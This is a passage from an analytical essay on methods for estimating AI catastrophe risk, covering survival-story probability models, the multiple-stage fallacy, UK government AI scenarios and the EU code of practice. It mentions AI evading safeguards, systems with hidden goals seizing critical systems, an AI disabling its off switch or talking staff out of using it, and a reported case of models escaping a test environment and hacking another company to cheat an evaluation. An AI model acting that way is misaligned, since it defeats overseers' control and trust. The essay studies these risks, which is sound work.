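Each safeguard still fails in 50 worlds, but both now fail in 34. Oversight therefore fails in 68% of the worlds where alignment has failed, so the last step uses 68%. If the two plateaus each fail half the time, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 8.5%. Using oversight's overall failure rate of 50% would give 6.25%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to technical safety methods, where several layers of protection help only if they don't all fail together.

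*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives a specific reason to expect such a correlation. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on such methods, a failure of alignment cuts that chance from 50% to 25% and raises the probability of doom from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50% already assumes that alignment has failed. The formula does require that assumption, but someone who writes down 50% may not have really imagined a world without any trustworthy AI.

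### Missing survival stories

The two premises leave no logical gap, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or doesn't, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or doesn't. But a false premise doesn't guarantee survival. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI without ever building a powerful system. The first premise would then be false, but humanity might still be destroyed. Their P(doom) excludes such cases because it covers only destruction by powerful AI.

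The stories under each premise are less obviously complete. AI might stay weak because a war destroys the chip factories, or because the economy collapses and nobody can pay for research. Neither case is a scientific barrier or a ban. Over a few thousand years this gap is probably small, since a war that stops research for 50 years only delays progress, and a collapse deep enough to stop research for millennia might well count as near-extinction. Over 50 years, though, the same war could be one of the main reasons AI stayed weak.

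Cappelen and colleagues list several odd cases in which powerful AI exists and humanity survives. Aliens or a god might intervene, people might turn themselves into digital minds, or hostile AI systems might keep one another in check. They treat digital minds as a special case of alignment and the other two as special cases of oversight. But someone estimating the odds of "reliably detect and disable" is unlikely to be thinking about aliens, so alien intervention is a weak match for oversight. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid weak matches of this kind by naming the gap.

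The stalemate between AI systems is the most serious of these cases. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) compares it to the situation among humans, where nobody has ended the world because nobody can do it alone and large groups are hard to organize. In such a stalemate, people might have no control over the AI systems at all. Stretching "oversight" to include this case, or adding a story called "anything else", makes the list logically complete. Dung objects that this doesn't fix the estimate, because a scenario affects a forecaster's number only if the forecaster has thought of it. The car experiments support this objection, because people in them gave "all other problems" far too low a probability.

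If *q* is the chance that some omitted story saves humanity after the four listed ones have failed, then

true P(doom) = calculated P(doom) × (1 − q)

If *q* is 20%, the moderate optimist's figure should be 5% rather than 6.25%, and the pessimist's should be 52.5% rather than 65.6%. Leaving out a story can only make the calculated figure too high, so Dung considers that figure an upper bound.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add the stalemate as a fifth story. They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare their task to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. But the host knows these reasons from experience with many absent guests, and there is no comparable experience of humanity surviving extremely powerful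 AI.

Grossi doubts that anyone can estimate the probability that the missing stories succeed. Giving "other" a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's probability of doom to 3.1%. If "other" turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, that probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for even a range. That seems a little too strong, because if the four original numbers are right, 6.25% remains an upper bound whatever "other" contains. The true figure could be higher if those numbers don't reflect correlated failures.

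Dung suggests combining this upper bound with a lower bound from the more common kind of argument, which lists the conditions for a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates a chance of catastrophe above 10% by 2070 and notes that figures from such a list are lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the conditions are false. An analyst can also add up the probabilities of several routes to catastrophe, provided the routes don't overlap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for an AI takeover. One route covers AI that lacks the first of two safety properties, and the other covers AI that has the first but lacks the second, so no case is counted twice.

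If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Carlsmith's 10% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% don't conflict in this way, because they belong to different people and use different definitions. Carlsmith counts permanent human disempowerment, some of which Cappelen and colleagues would class as survival.

### A ban and scientific barriers in the same world

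Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a castaway who needs a boat from either of two companies. If both companies send boats, the castaway can board only one, but either would have saved them. To estimate the chance of rescue, the castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat when the first doesn't.

Suppose that, in 100 worlds, scientific barriers would be enough to stop powerful AI in 50, a ban would be enough in 40, and both would be enough in 30. At least one of them works in 60 worlds, so both fail in 40. Here are four ways to calculate that:

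| Method | Worlds where both fail |
|---|---|
| Add the two successes: 100 − (50 + 40) | 10 |
| Multiply the overall failure rates: 0.5 × 0.6 | 30 |
| Barriers first, then a ban where they fail: 0.5 × 0.8 | 40 |
| A ban first, then barriers where it fails: 0.6 × 0.67 | 40 |

The overlap distorts the total in the first two rows but not in the last two. The order of the stories changes only which story the overlapping worlds are counted under. The ban is counted as saving ten worlds if barriers come first and 40 if the ban comes first. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a ban should use the smaller number, because in the other 30 worlds the ban has drawbacks but doesn't affect whether humanity survives.

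Partial measures are harder to handle. Suppose powerful AI requires enormous data centers, and a treaty forbids those but allows smaller ones. Neither the technical requirement nor the treaty would stop powerful AI alone, but together they do. A forecaster who assumes that powerful AI is easy to build whenever scientific barriers fail to stop it will think the treaty useless, miss this case, and overestimate the probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues let readers decide whether borderline cases are technical or cultural plateaus, which doesn't distort the total as long as each case is assigned to one of them.

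A policy can also change the chances of several stories at once. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose we start from the moderate optimist's estimates, and funding better oversight raises its chance of success from 50% to 75%. This halves the probability of doom to 3.1% if nothing else changes. But if fewer accidents also reduce the chance of a ban from 50% to 20%, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%, which removes most of the benefit.

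Grossi describes an effect in the other direction, in which an attempted ban might dry up research funding without stopping powerful AI for good. When it arrived, people would understand it less well and have outdated methods for controlling it. So the chance that oversight fails may depend on whether people had first tried and failed to ban AI.

### With and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the bad outcomes instead of the good ones. They consider three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that can't be reversed, and the loss of any meaningful human influence over the future. Let E mean that at least one of these occurs, and K that AI leads to a specified catastrophe on the scale of a civilization. Then

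P(E) = P(E and K) + P(E and not K)

The two parts can't overlap, and together they include every case of E. The first part is the chance of the catastrophe times the chance that it leads to one of the three endpoints. If those chances are 10% and 20%, the first part is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If 3% of the futures without that catastrophe reach an endpoint, the second part is 0.9 × 0.03 = 2.7%, and the total is 4.7%. These figures are invented, since Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimate.

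An analyst who considered only the catastrophe would miss more than half of this total. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second part must explicitly assume that it is zero. The second part includes gradual disempowerment without a collapse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a collapse, so it would usually fall in the first part, along with sudden takeovers.

"Not K" works like the residual category in a fault tree and has the same weakness. It includes routes to ruin that nobody has imagined, but an analyst who thinks only of gradual disempowerment is likely to assign it too low a probability. That omission makes this scheme's figure too low, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' figure is too high if they forget a way to survive.

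The three endpoints can overlap, so their separate probabilities don't determine the chance of avoiding all of them. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction, an 80% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70% chance of keeping its influence. Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of avoiding all three, but assumes the endpoints are independent. The chance could be as low as 40%, if no two endpoints ever occur together, or as high as 70%, if extinction and collapse occur only in futures where people also lose their influence.

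### The multiple-stage objection

In a 2016 post, Yudkowsky warned against the practice of dividing an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

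Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People fail to condition on the earlier stages, or don't change their minds enough when they only imagine those stages happening. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

In Cappelen and colleagues' model, doom requires all four survival stories to fail, so these errors would mostly make doom look too unlikely. A forecaster who believes each story has a 90% chance of failing should get a 66% probability of doom. If the forecaster says 70% instead because 90% sounds overconfident, that probability drops to 24%. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one Dung describes, and nobody knows which is larger.

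In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied to Yudkowsky, who had called one of Kaufman's estimates about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he defended the method as a standard way to predict how many customers will complete a series of steps. Too many residual categories can distort a total as badly as having none, and Kaufman did admit to that mistake. The first version of his estimate had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons.

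Carlsmith adds that using very few stages can also hide how many things must all be true. Dividing a question at least lets critics see which number they disagree with. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares compared Carlsmith's earlier estimate of 5% with a quick estimate of 77%. Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of the multi-stage fallacy.

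Even when the stages are conditional, they can leave out routes to disaster. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five conditional probabilities (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) and got a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky's research institute, objected that the stages omitted other routes, including deliberate misuse. The blogger had separately given misuse a probability of 8%, about three times the result of the calculation.

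Harms also shows how stages can make doom look too *likely*. If humanity must survive each of the next 100 years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems reasonable, the chance of doom comes to 63%. Cappelen and colleagues argue similarly against oversight, saying that small risks build up over thousands of years. A 0.1% risk each year would also come to 63% over a thousand years. But if oversight had already worked for 500 years, people would have good reason to think the annual risk was now lower than 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues' partial answer is that AI would also keep getting more powerful.

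Forecasters can check their numbers by dividing the stages differently. Oversight, for example, requires people both to detect a dangerous system and to disable it. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance should give each step about 71%, if the two are equally likely to succeed. If they give each step 50% instead, oversight's chance falls to 25% and the moderate optimist's P(doom) rises from 6.25% to 9.4% purely because of the split.

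## Scenario planning: the UK government's five AI futures

Scenario planners usually don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, because they want to prepare for several futures instead of predicting one. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, wrote five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) included short versions just before that year's AI Safety Summit, and GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the full account.

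### Five uncertainties and five stories

With advice from more than 70 experts, GO-Science listed 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict, such as investment and public sentiment. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable the most advanced AI becomes, who can get access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The five stories combine these in different ways:

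- *Unpredictable Advanced AI.* Open-source developers build highly capable AI agents that anyone can use. Accidents and attacks follow, along with scientific breakthroughs.
- *AI Disrupts the Workforce.* Technology companies sell reliable but specialized systems that replace workers in accounting, transport and other fields, and the public turns against AI.
- *AI "Wild West".* Many companies and states offer moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to keep up with fraud and other misuse.
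- *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge.* A big company releases a system that seems able to do almost any mental task. Life improves, but nobody can test the system for every use, and it may be able to get around its safeguards.
- *AI Disappoints.* Progress is slow, businesses struggle to use AI, and investors move on to other technologies.

GO-Science scored each story from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five uncertainties:

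| | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science calls the five scenarios plausible, meaning that the experts generally felt they could happen, but says that scenarios are never predictions. It expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so they are not mutually exclusive.

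The scenarios aren't exhaustive either. GO-Science left out new UK policies so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. It also left out any mostly favorable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and interesting. The other eight had also passed the plausibility check, so losing the vote doesn't mean they are less likely than the five chosen.

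The five scenarios therefore cover 16% of the 32 combinations. The five-point scale gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, of which the scenarios cover 0.16%. If GO-Science had kept all 27 factors separate, with two outcomes each, there would have been about 134 million combinations.

These percentages make the set look worse than it is, because many combinations barely differ. A better test is whether each pair of outcomes, such as open access and high safety, appears together in at least one scenario. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, each of which can be high-high, high-low, low-high or low-low, making 40 cases. If scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the five scenarios cover 24 of them.

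Half of the 16 missing cases involve strong global cooperation, and no scenario scores above 3 for it. GO-Science still concludes that officials should pursue cooperation whatever happens, because AI's problems are harder to manage without it. That is probably right, but the scenarios can't support it because none of them shows a world with strong cooperation for comparison.

Access and safety also vary together across the five scenarios. Safety scores 1 or 2 in both scenarios with open access, and 4 or 5 in all three with restricted access. An official who uses the scenarios to test a policy for open-source AI therefore can't learn how it would work if open systems were safe or closed ones were unsafe.

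GO-Science may have ruled out some of the missing pairs as implausible, though its account of the method doesn't list which. Six scenarios are enough to show all 40 cases if every pair is possible, so a shortage of scenarios was not the main obstacle. In one such set of six, every uncertainty is low in the first scenario, and each is high in three of the other five, with a different set of three for each.

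Even all 32 combinations would leave gaps, because each is made up only of extremes. At the "higher use" extreme, AI is part of daily life, companies are open about using it, and the public feels positive. At the opposite extreme, people use AI less, companies hide their use of it, and the public feels negative. A country where everyone uses AI and most people resent it fits neither. GO-Science admits that the extremes are "unrealistically binary" and brought back intermediate outcomes when it wrote the stories.

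### The two-by-two method

Many planners build scenarios from only two uncertainties, a method described in *Futures toolkit edition 2* (2024), a UK government guide for officials. A group starts with at least ten critical uncertainties and describes each as a line between two opposite outcomes. It then chooses the two that matter most, or combines several into two broader ones, and crosses the two lines to make four boxes. Participants describe life in each box and give it a memorable name.

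If a group chose capability and access, it could sort GO-Science's scenarios like this:

| | Restricted access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | AI Disrupts the Workforce; Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| **Low capability** | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" (roughly) |

The top left box contains two different problems. In one, dependable machines put people out of work, and in the other, a system that nobody fully understands might escape control. A group that had started with these two axes would have written one story for that box and probably missed the second problem. The uncertainties not chosen as axes can still appear as details of a story, but the group no longer varies them systematically.

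In the toolkit, the axes should also be independent of each other, which is hard to achieve. For example, advanced AI and heavy use might each have a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, each of the four boxes has a 25% chance. But if heavy use has a 90% chance when AI is advanced and a 10% chance when it isn't, two boxes have a 45% chance each and the other two have 5% each. The diagram still shows four equal boxes, so the group may spend half its time on scenarios with a combined chance of 10%.

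GO-Science's updated scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), define good axes as independent but include tables of how their own axes affect one another. More capable AI, for example, tends to mean more use, more job losses and less security. Unlikely combinations can still be instructive. GO-Science notes that people might make little use of very capable AI because of laws, habits or high prices, which would matter to a minister counting on AI to raise productivity.

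Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, report that researchers have called the two-by-two matrix the "standard" approach, yet planners interpret it quite differently, even within the same school. They want planners to state which version they are using and warn that the method is harder than it looks, but they don't reject it.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

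A scenario with more detail is easier to picture, but every added detail makes it less probable. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is at most 1, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. People often judge otherwise, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, published in 1983, students read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Given a direct choice, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

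Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the narrower event seem more than three times as likely.

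GO-Science's stories contain many such reasons. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, so open-source developers look for designs that need less computing power, and they make a breakthrough late in the decade. To illustrate with invented figures, if the disruption has a 20% chance, the search a 50% chance given the disruption, and the breakthrough a 30% chance given both, the whole story has a 3% chance. The chance that powerful open-source AI arrives by any route could be ten times higher.

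The plausible chain of causes may make readers think the story is much likelier than 3%. Readers may also notice that the chip shortage never happened and dismiss powerful open-source AI altogether, although it could arrive in other ways. Planners can avoid both mistakes by treating the outcome they want officials to prepare for separately from the particular events that lead to it in the story.

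This bias seems to contradict Yudkowsky's complaint that dividing an event into stages makes it look too *unlikely*, but the two effects probably come from different tasks. People who assign a probability to every stage and multiply them see the total shrink, while readers of a story only notice that each step leads naturally to the next.

### Morphological analysis

GO-Science drew on general morphological analysis to handle more than two uncertainties. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy problems in Sweden. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem and the possible values of each, forms every combination, and removes any that contain two inconsistent values.

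A small example for AI could have these three dimensions:

- *Capability:* modest, expert-level or superhuman.
- *Access:* closed, meaning that every copy runs on the developer's own computers, or open, meaning that anyone can download a copy.
- *Shutdown:* the developer can stop every copy, or it can't.

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and 16 pairs of values to check. One pair looks inconsistent. If anyone can download the system, the developer has no way to stop the copies on other people's computers. Striking out that pair removes three combinations:

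| | Closed, can stop | Closed, can't stop | Open, can stop | Open, can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | Possible | Passes every pair check | Struck out | Possible |
| **Expert-level** | Possible | Possible | Struck out | Possible |
| **Superhuman** | Possible | Possible | Struck out | Possible |

Of the nine remaining combinations, the one in the second column of the top row is suspicious. It describes a modest, closed system that is impossible to stop. Any two of these properties can occur together. A modest system can be closed, a modest system can be impossible to stop if it is open, and a closed system can be impossible to stop if it is clever enough to disable the switch or talk the staff out of using it. But a modest system on the developer's own computers can't resist someone turning them off. Checking pairs misses this, so the analyst has to read through the surviving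 combinations to catch it.

Checking pairs saves little work in such a small example, but it saves much more as the number of dimensions grows. Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

The struck-out column also shows how a planner can rule out a future that a policy is meant to create. The pair is inconsistent only with current technology, because a government could require manufacturers to build a remote off switch into AI chips. GO-Science itself suggests that officials may need ways to shut down open-source models after release. To avoid this mistake, Ritchey distinguishes pairs that are contradictory by definition from pairs that merely seem unrealistic. GO-Science removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent, and readers can't tell how many belonged to each kind.

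Before any combinations are removed, the full set is necessarily exhaustive, provided the values listed for each dimension are. But it is exhaustive only for the dimensions listed. The example has no dimension for whether countries cooperate, and adding one with two values would double the number of combinations from 12 to 24.

In *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) used the method to lay out alternative AI futures and asked experts to rate their likelihood and impact. The experts were fairly confident that many AI systems would interact, and less certain about a single powerful agent. They were also concerned about misaligned and influence-seeking systems. Ratings like these help an analyst decide which values deserve attention.

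The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* starts with six familiar dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. It describes each along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human or an AI caused it, then traces the steps from hazard to harm. With just two values for each dimension, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so at least 122 are left unexamined. Most of these may be uninteresting, but someone looking for neglected risks could start there.

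Two careful teams could use the same dimensions and produce different scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, combined morphological analysis with expert groups to write its own scenarios for advanced AI. It presents the result as a record of the choices it made, not as a method others could repeat.

### The 2023 scenarios three years later

GO-Science gave each of its 2023 scenarios some turning points for 2025. Most of the evidence for checking them is in the GO-Science update of June 2026. Here is one turning point from each:

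| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict causes a severe shortage of advanced chips | The computing power of leading AI clusters kept growing fast |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centers pushes developers toward specialized AI | The leading systems became more general |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI worldwide | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of its Western rivals' costs |
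| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Competition between laboratories speeds up progress | Developers released new systems rapidly to outdo one another |
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out and many start-ups fail | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

Two of the five turning points came true, and they belong to different scenarios. This doesn't count against the set, because GO-Science had said that the real future would mix elements of several scenarios. "AI Disappoints" has matched events least closely. In that scenario, AI still struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030, but the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

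The combination that emerged, open access with heavy use, is among the 16 pairs missing from the 2023 set. By late 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and models that anyone could download were only about three months behind the best closed ones. Businesses were slower to adopt AI, with only about a quarter of UK firms using it in 2026. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 had expected open-source models not to catch up with the leading laboratories. They still hadn't, but a three-month lag makes little difference to most users.

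The 2026 set again has five scenarios:

- *Slow Burn.* Progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected.
- *Open Frontier.* Progress slows, but cheap open models spread widely and many people misuse them.
- *Augmented Growth.* Progress continues, people keep working alongside AI, and the economy booms.
- *Transformation Economy.* Progress continues, and AI replaces large numbers of office workers.
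- *Take-Off.* Progress accelerates, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems.

GO-Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty because the old "use" axis had mixed up how much people use AI with what it does to their jobs. This doubles the number of extreme combinations to 64, so five scenarios now cover 8% of them instead of 16%. Still, the new set fills some important gaps. "Take-Off" combines restricted access with unsafe AI, "Open Frontier" combines open access with slow progress, and "Augmented Growth" describes a fairly hopeful future.

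GO-Science merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" into "Take-Off" because they overlapped. Yet their 2023 scores differed by a total of 11 points across the five uncertainties, more than those of any other pair except "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI Disappoints". Both stories were about dangerous advanced AI, a theme the axes didn't capture. GO-Science also lowered the safety score for "Knife's Edge" from 4 to 1, partly to reflect its main themes better, which suggests that the original score didn't fit a story about AI evading its safeguards.

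The scores are also hard to compare between the old and new scenarios because the scale's starting point changed. "Open Frontier" gets 1 for capability, while its predecessor "Wild West" got 3, although the AI in "Open Frontier" is far more capable and writes nearly all software. GO-Science also gives "Slow Burn" two different scores for access, a 3 in the story itself and a 2 in the comparison with the old set.

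The new scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates. Together, these groups cover every possible speed of progress. But GO-Science also describes each group by what AI can do in 2030, and those descriptions leave a gap. In the middle group, AI matches most people at most mental tasks and beats them in certain areas. In the fastest group, it beats experts at virtually everything. An AI that beat experts at two thirds of all mental tasks would fall between these two groups.

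### What a small set can test

Planners' scenarios don't need to cover every future, because their purpose is to test plans and make officials consider futures they would otherwise ignore. The toolkit says that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can include, and calls choosing among them "as much art as science". GO-Science says that its 2026 scenarios aren't meant to be exhaustive, and it doesn't estimate their likelihood.

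This defense works when a plan fails in one of the scenarios. For example, a law that places safety duties only on the company that first develops a model fails in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where anyone can adapt a powerful model after release. One plausible scenario is enough to expose the weakness, however many others are missing. The defense is much weaker when a plan passes all five scenarios, because the plan may still fail in one that was left out, just as a taxonomy that fits every known case may not fit the next one.

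The missing scenarios can also bias the test. All five of the 2023 futures were troubled, so a policy of slowing AI down could look sensible in every one. The policy's main drawback, delaying medical and economic benefits, would be clearest in a future where AI was going well, and the set had none. The same bias may have affected a public consultation in which a research company showed the scenarios to 32 people. They considered safety more important than capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The organizers reminded them that happier futures were plausible, but this reminder was less vivid than the five troubled scenarios.

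Planners can make a small set of scenarios more useful by comparing options across them for flexibility, diversity and insurability, as George Wright and Paul Goodwin recommend in a 2009 paper on planning when little is predictable. A government that can easily reverse a decision, has spread its risk across several options or has insured against its worst losses depends less on having imagined the right future.

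Probabilities become hard to avoid when money is limited. If one program would prevent £10 billion of losses in "Transformation Economy" and another would prevent the same losses in "Open Frontier" at the same cost, a minister who can afford only one has to decide which future is more likely, without help from the scenarios.

### When readers treat scenarios as a forecast

Readers who want probabilities may infer them from the number of scenarios. The experiments on partition dependence suggest that people lean toward giving each listed possibility an equal share, which would be 20% for each of five scenarios. In 2023, two of the five scenarios had the highest capability score. After the merger, only one of the 2026 scenarios has AI taking off. A reader who counts scenarios might conclude that GO-Science now considers extreme AI half as likely as before, even though AI advanced dramatically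 between 2023 and 2026.

GO-Science sometimes encourages this kind of counting. One of its key findings is that various pressures drive rapid adoption of AI "in most futures". But GO-Science wrote its scenarios to differ from one another, not to be a random sample of futures, so the share of them in which something happens isn't evidence of its probability.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to test its own plans, but kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It assumed that highly capable AI will exist, on the grounds that the question for the health service is how to use such systems, not whether they will exist. That forecast may well be right, but without the other scenarios the test can't show what would happen to a hospital that had cut its staff in expectation of AI that arrived late.

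## Risk lists that decide legal duties: the EU code of practice

When a list of risks determines legal duties, companies use it to decide what they have to test. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show developers how to do this, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess and gives a procedure for identifying others.

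Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those who don't must comply with the Act in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The Code was still in use that October, when the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave companies guidance on one of the Code's commitments.

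### What makes a risk systemic

The Act's definition, in Article 3(65), has three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
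- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

The first condition excludes the most risks. Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of voters the wrong polling date. The error harms an election, and every product built on the same model may repeat it. But weak models make such errors too, probably more often, so the risk arguably isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Perhaps only the most advanced models could talk thousands of people out of voting through long, personalized conversations. If so, that risk meets all three conditions.

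Because the definition compares models with the best ones available, a risk could leave the category without getting smaller. Suppose only three models can plan a certain kind of cyberattack this year, but next year fifty can, and the best models can do harder things. On a strict reading, the attack would no longer be specific to the most advanced capabilities, even though many more people could launch it.

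A separate article determines which *models* the rules cover. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models because of their capabilities or impact. A later dispute centered on the difference between classifying models and classifying risks.

### Four named risks and a procedure

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with these models, lists four "specified systemic risks":

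- *"Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear"*: the model helps to cause attacks or accidents of these kinds.
- *"Loss of control"*: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- *"Cyber offence"*: the model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
- *"Harmful manipulation"*: "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large groups or at people who make important decisions.

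To find other risks, a signatory starts from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The Code describes these types as "distinct but in some cases overlapping" and adds about a dozen examples, including discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. The signatory lists the risks its model might pose, taking into account incidents, near misses and any information from the AI Office. It then decides which of them are systemic by considering each risk's nature and sources, such as whether the harm would be hard to reverse or whether the model tends to be biased.

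The company follows the same steps for every risk it identifies, whether or not the Code names it. It writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. For the four named risks, however, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if such levels don't suit that risk.

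The five types come close to being exhaustive, since "society as a whole" excludes very little. The Code effectively has four named branches and an "other" branch, but a risk enters "other" only if the company judges it systemic. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will overlook risks in that branch, though the dozen examples should help by bringing specific harms to mind. The AI Office is well placed to check for omissions because signatories must report their assessments to it. If no company ever identified a fifth risk, that would probably mean the procedure had become a formality.

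The risks named in the code overlap. In mid-2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on an evaluation. The case, discussed in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), involves both loss of control and an AI-run cyberattack. In a list of duties, as in a checklist, such an overlap leads at most to some duplicated work.

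### Thirteen categories from the literature

A few months before the Code took its final form, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) collected the systemic risks that academics had written about. The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the team kept 86 papers. The team identified 13 categories of risk in these papers and 50 sources of risk, such as dangerous development races, automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and many organizations' dependence on the same few models.

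Compared with the final Code, the 13 categories come out like this:

| Category | Status in the Code | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Mandatory | Loss of control |
| Warfare | Mandatory | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Security | Partly mandatory | Cyber offence; arms races and instability left to the procedure |
| Information | Partly mandatory | Harmful manipulation; accidental falsehoods left to the procedure |
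| Democracy | Partly mandatory | Harmful manipulation; other harm to democratic processes left to the procedure |
| Discrimination | Left to the procedure | Example: non-discrimination |
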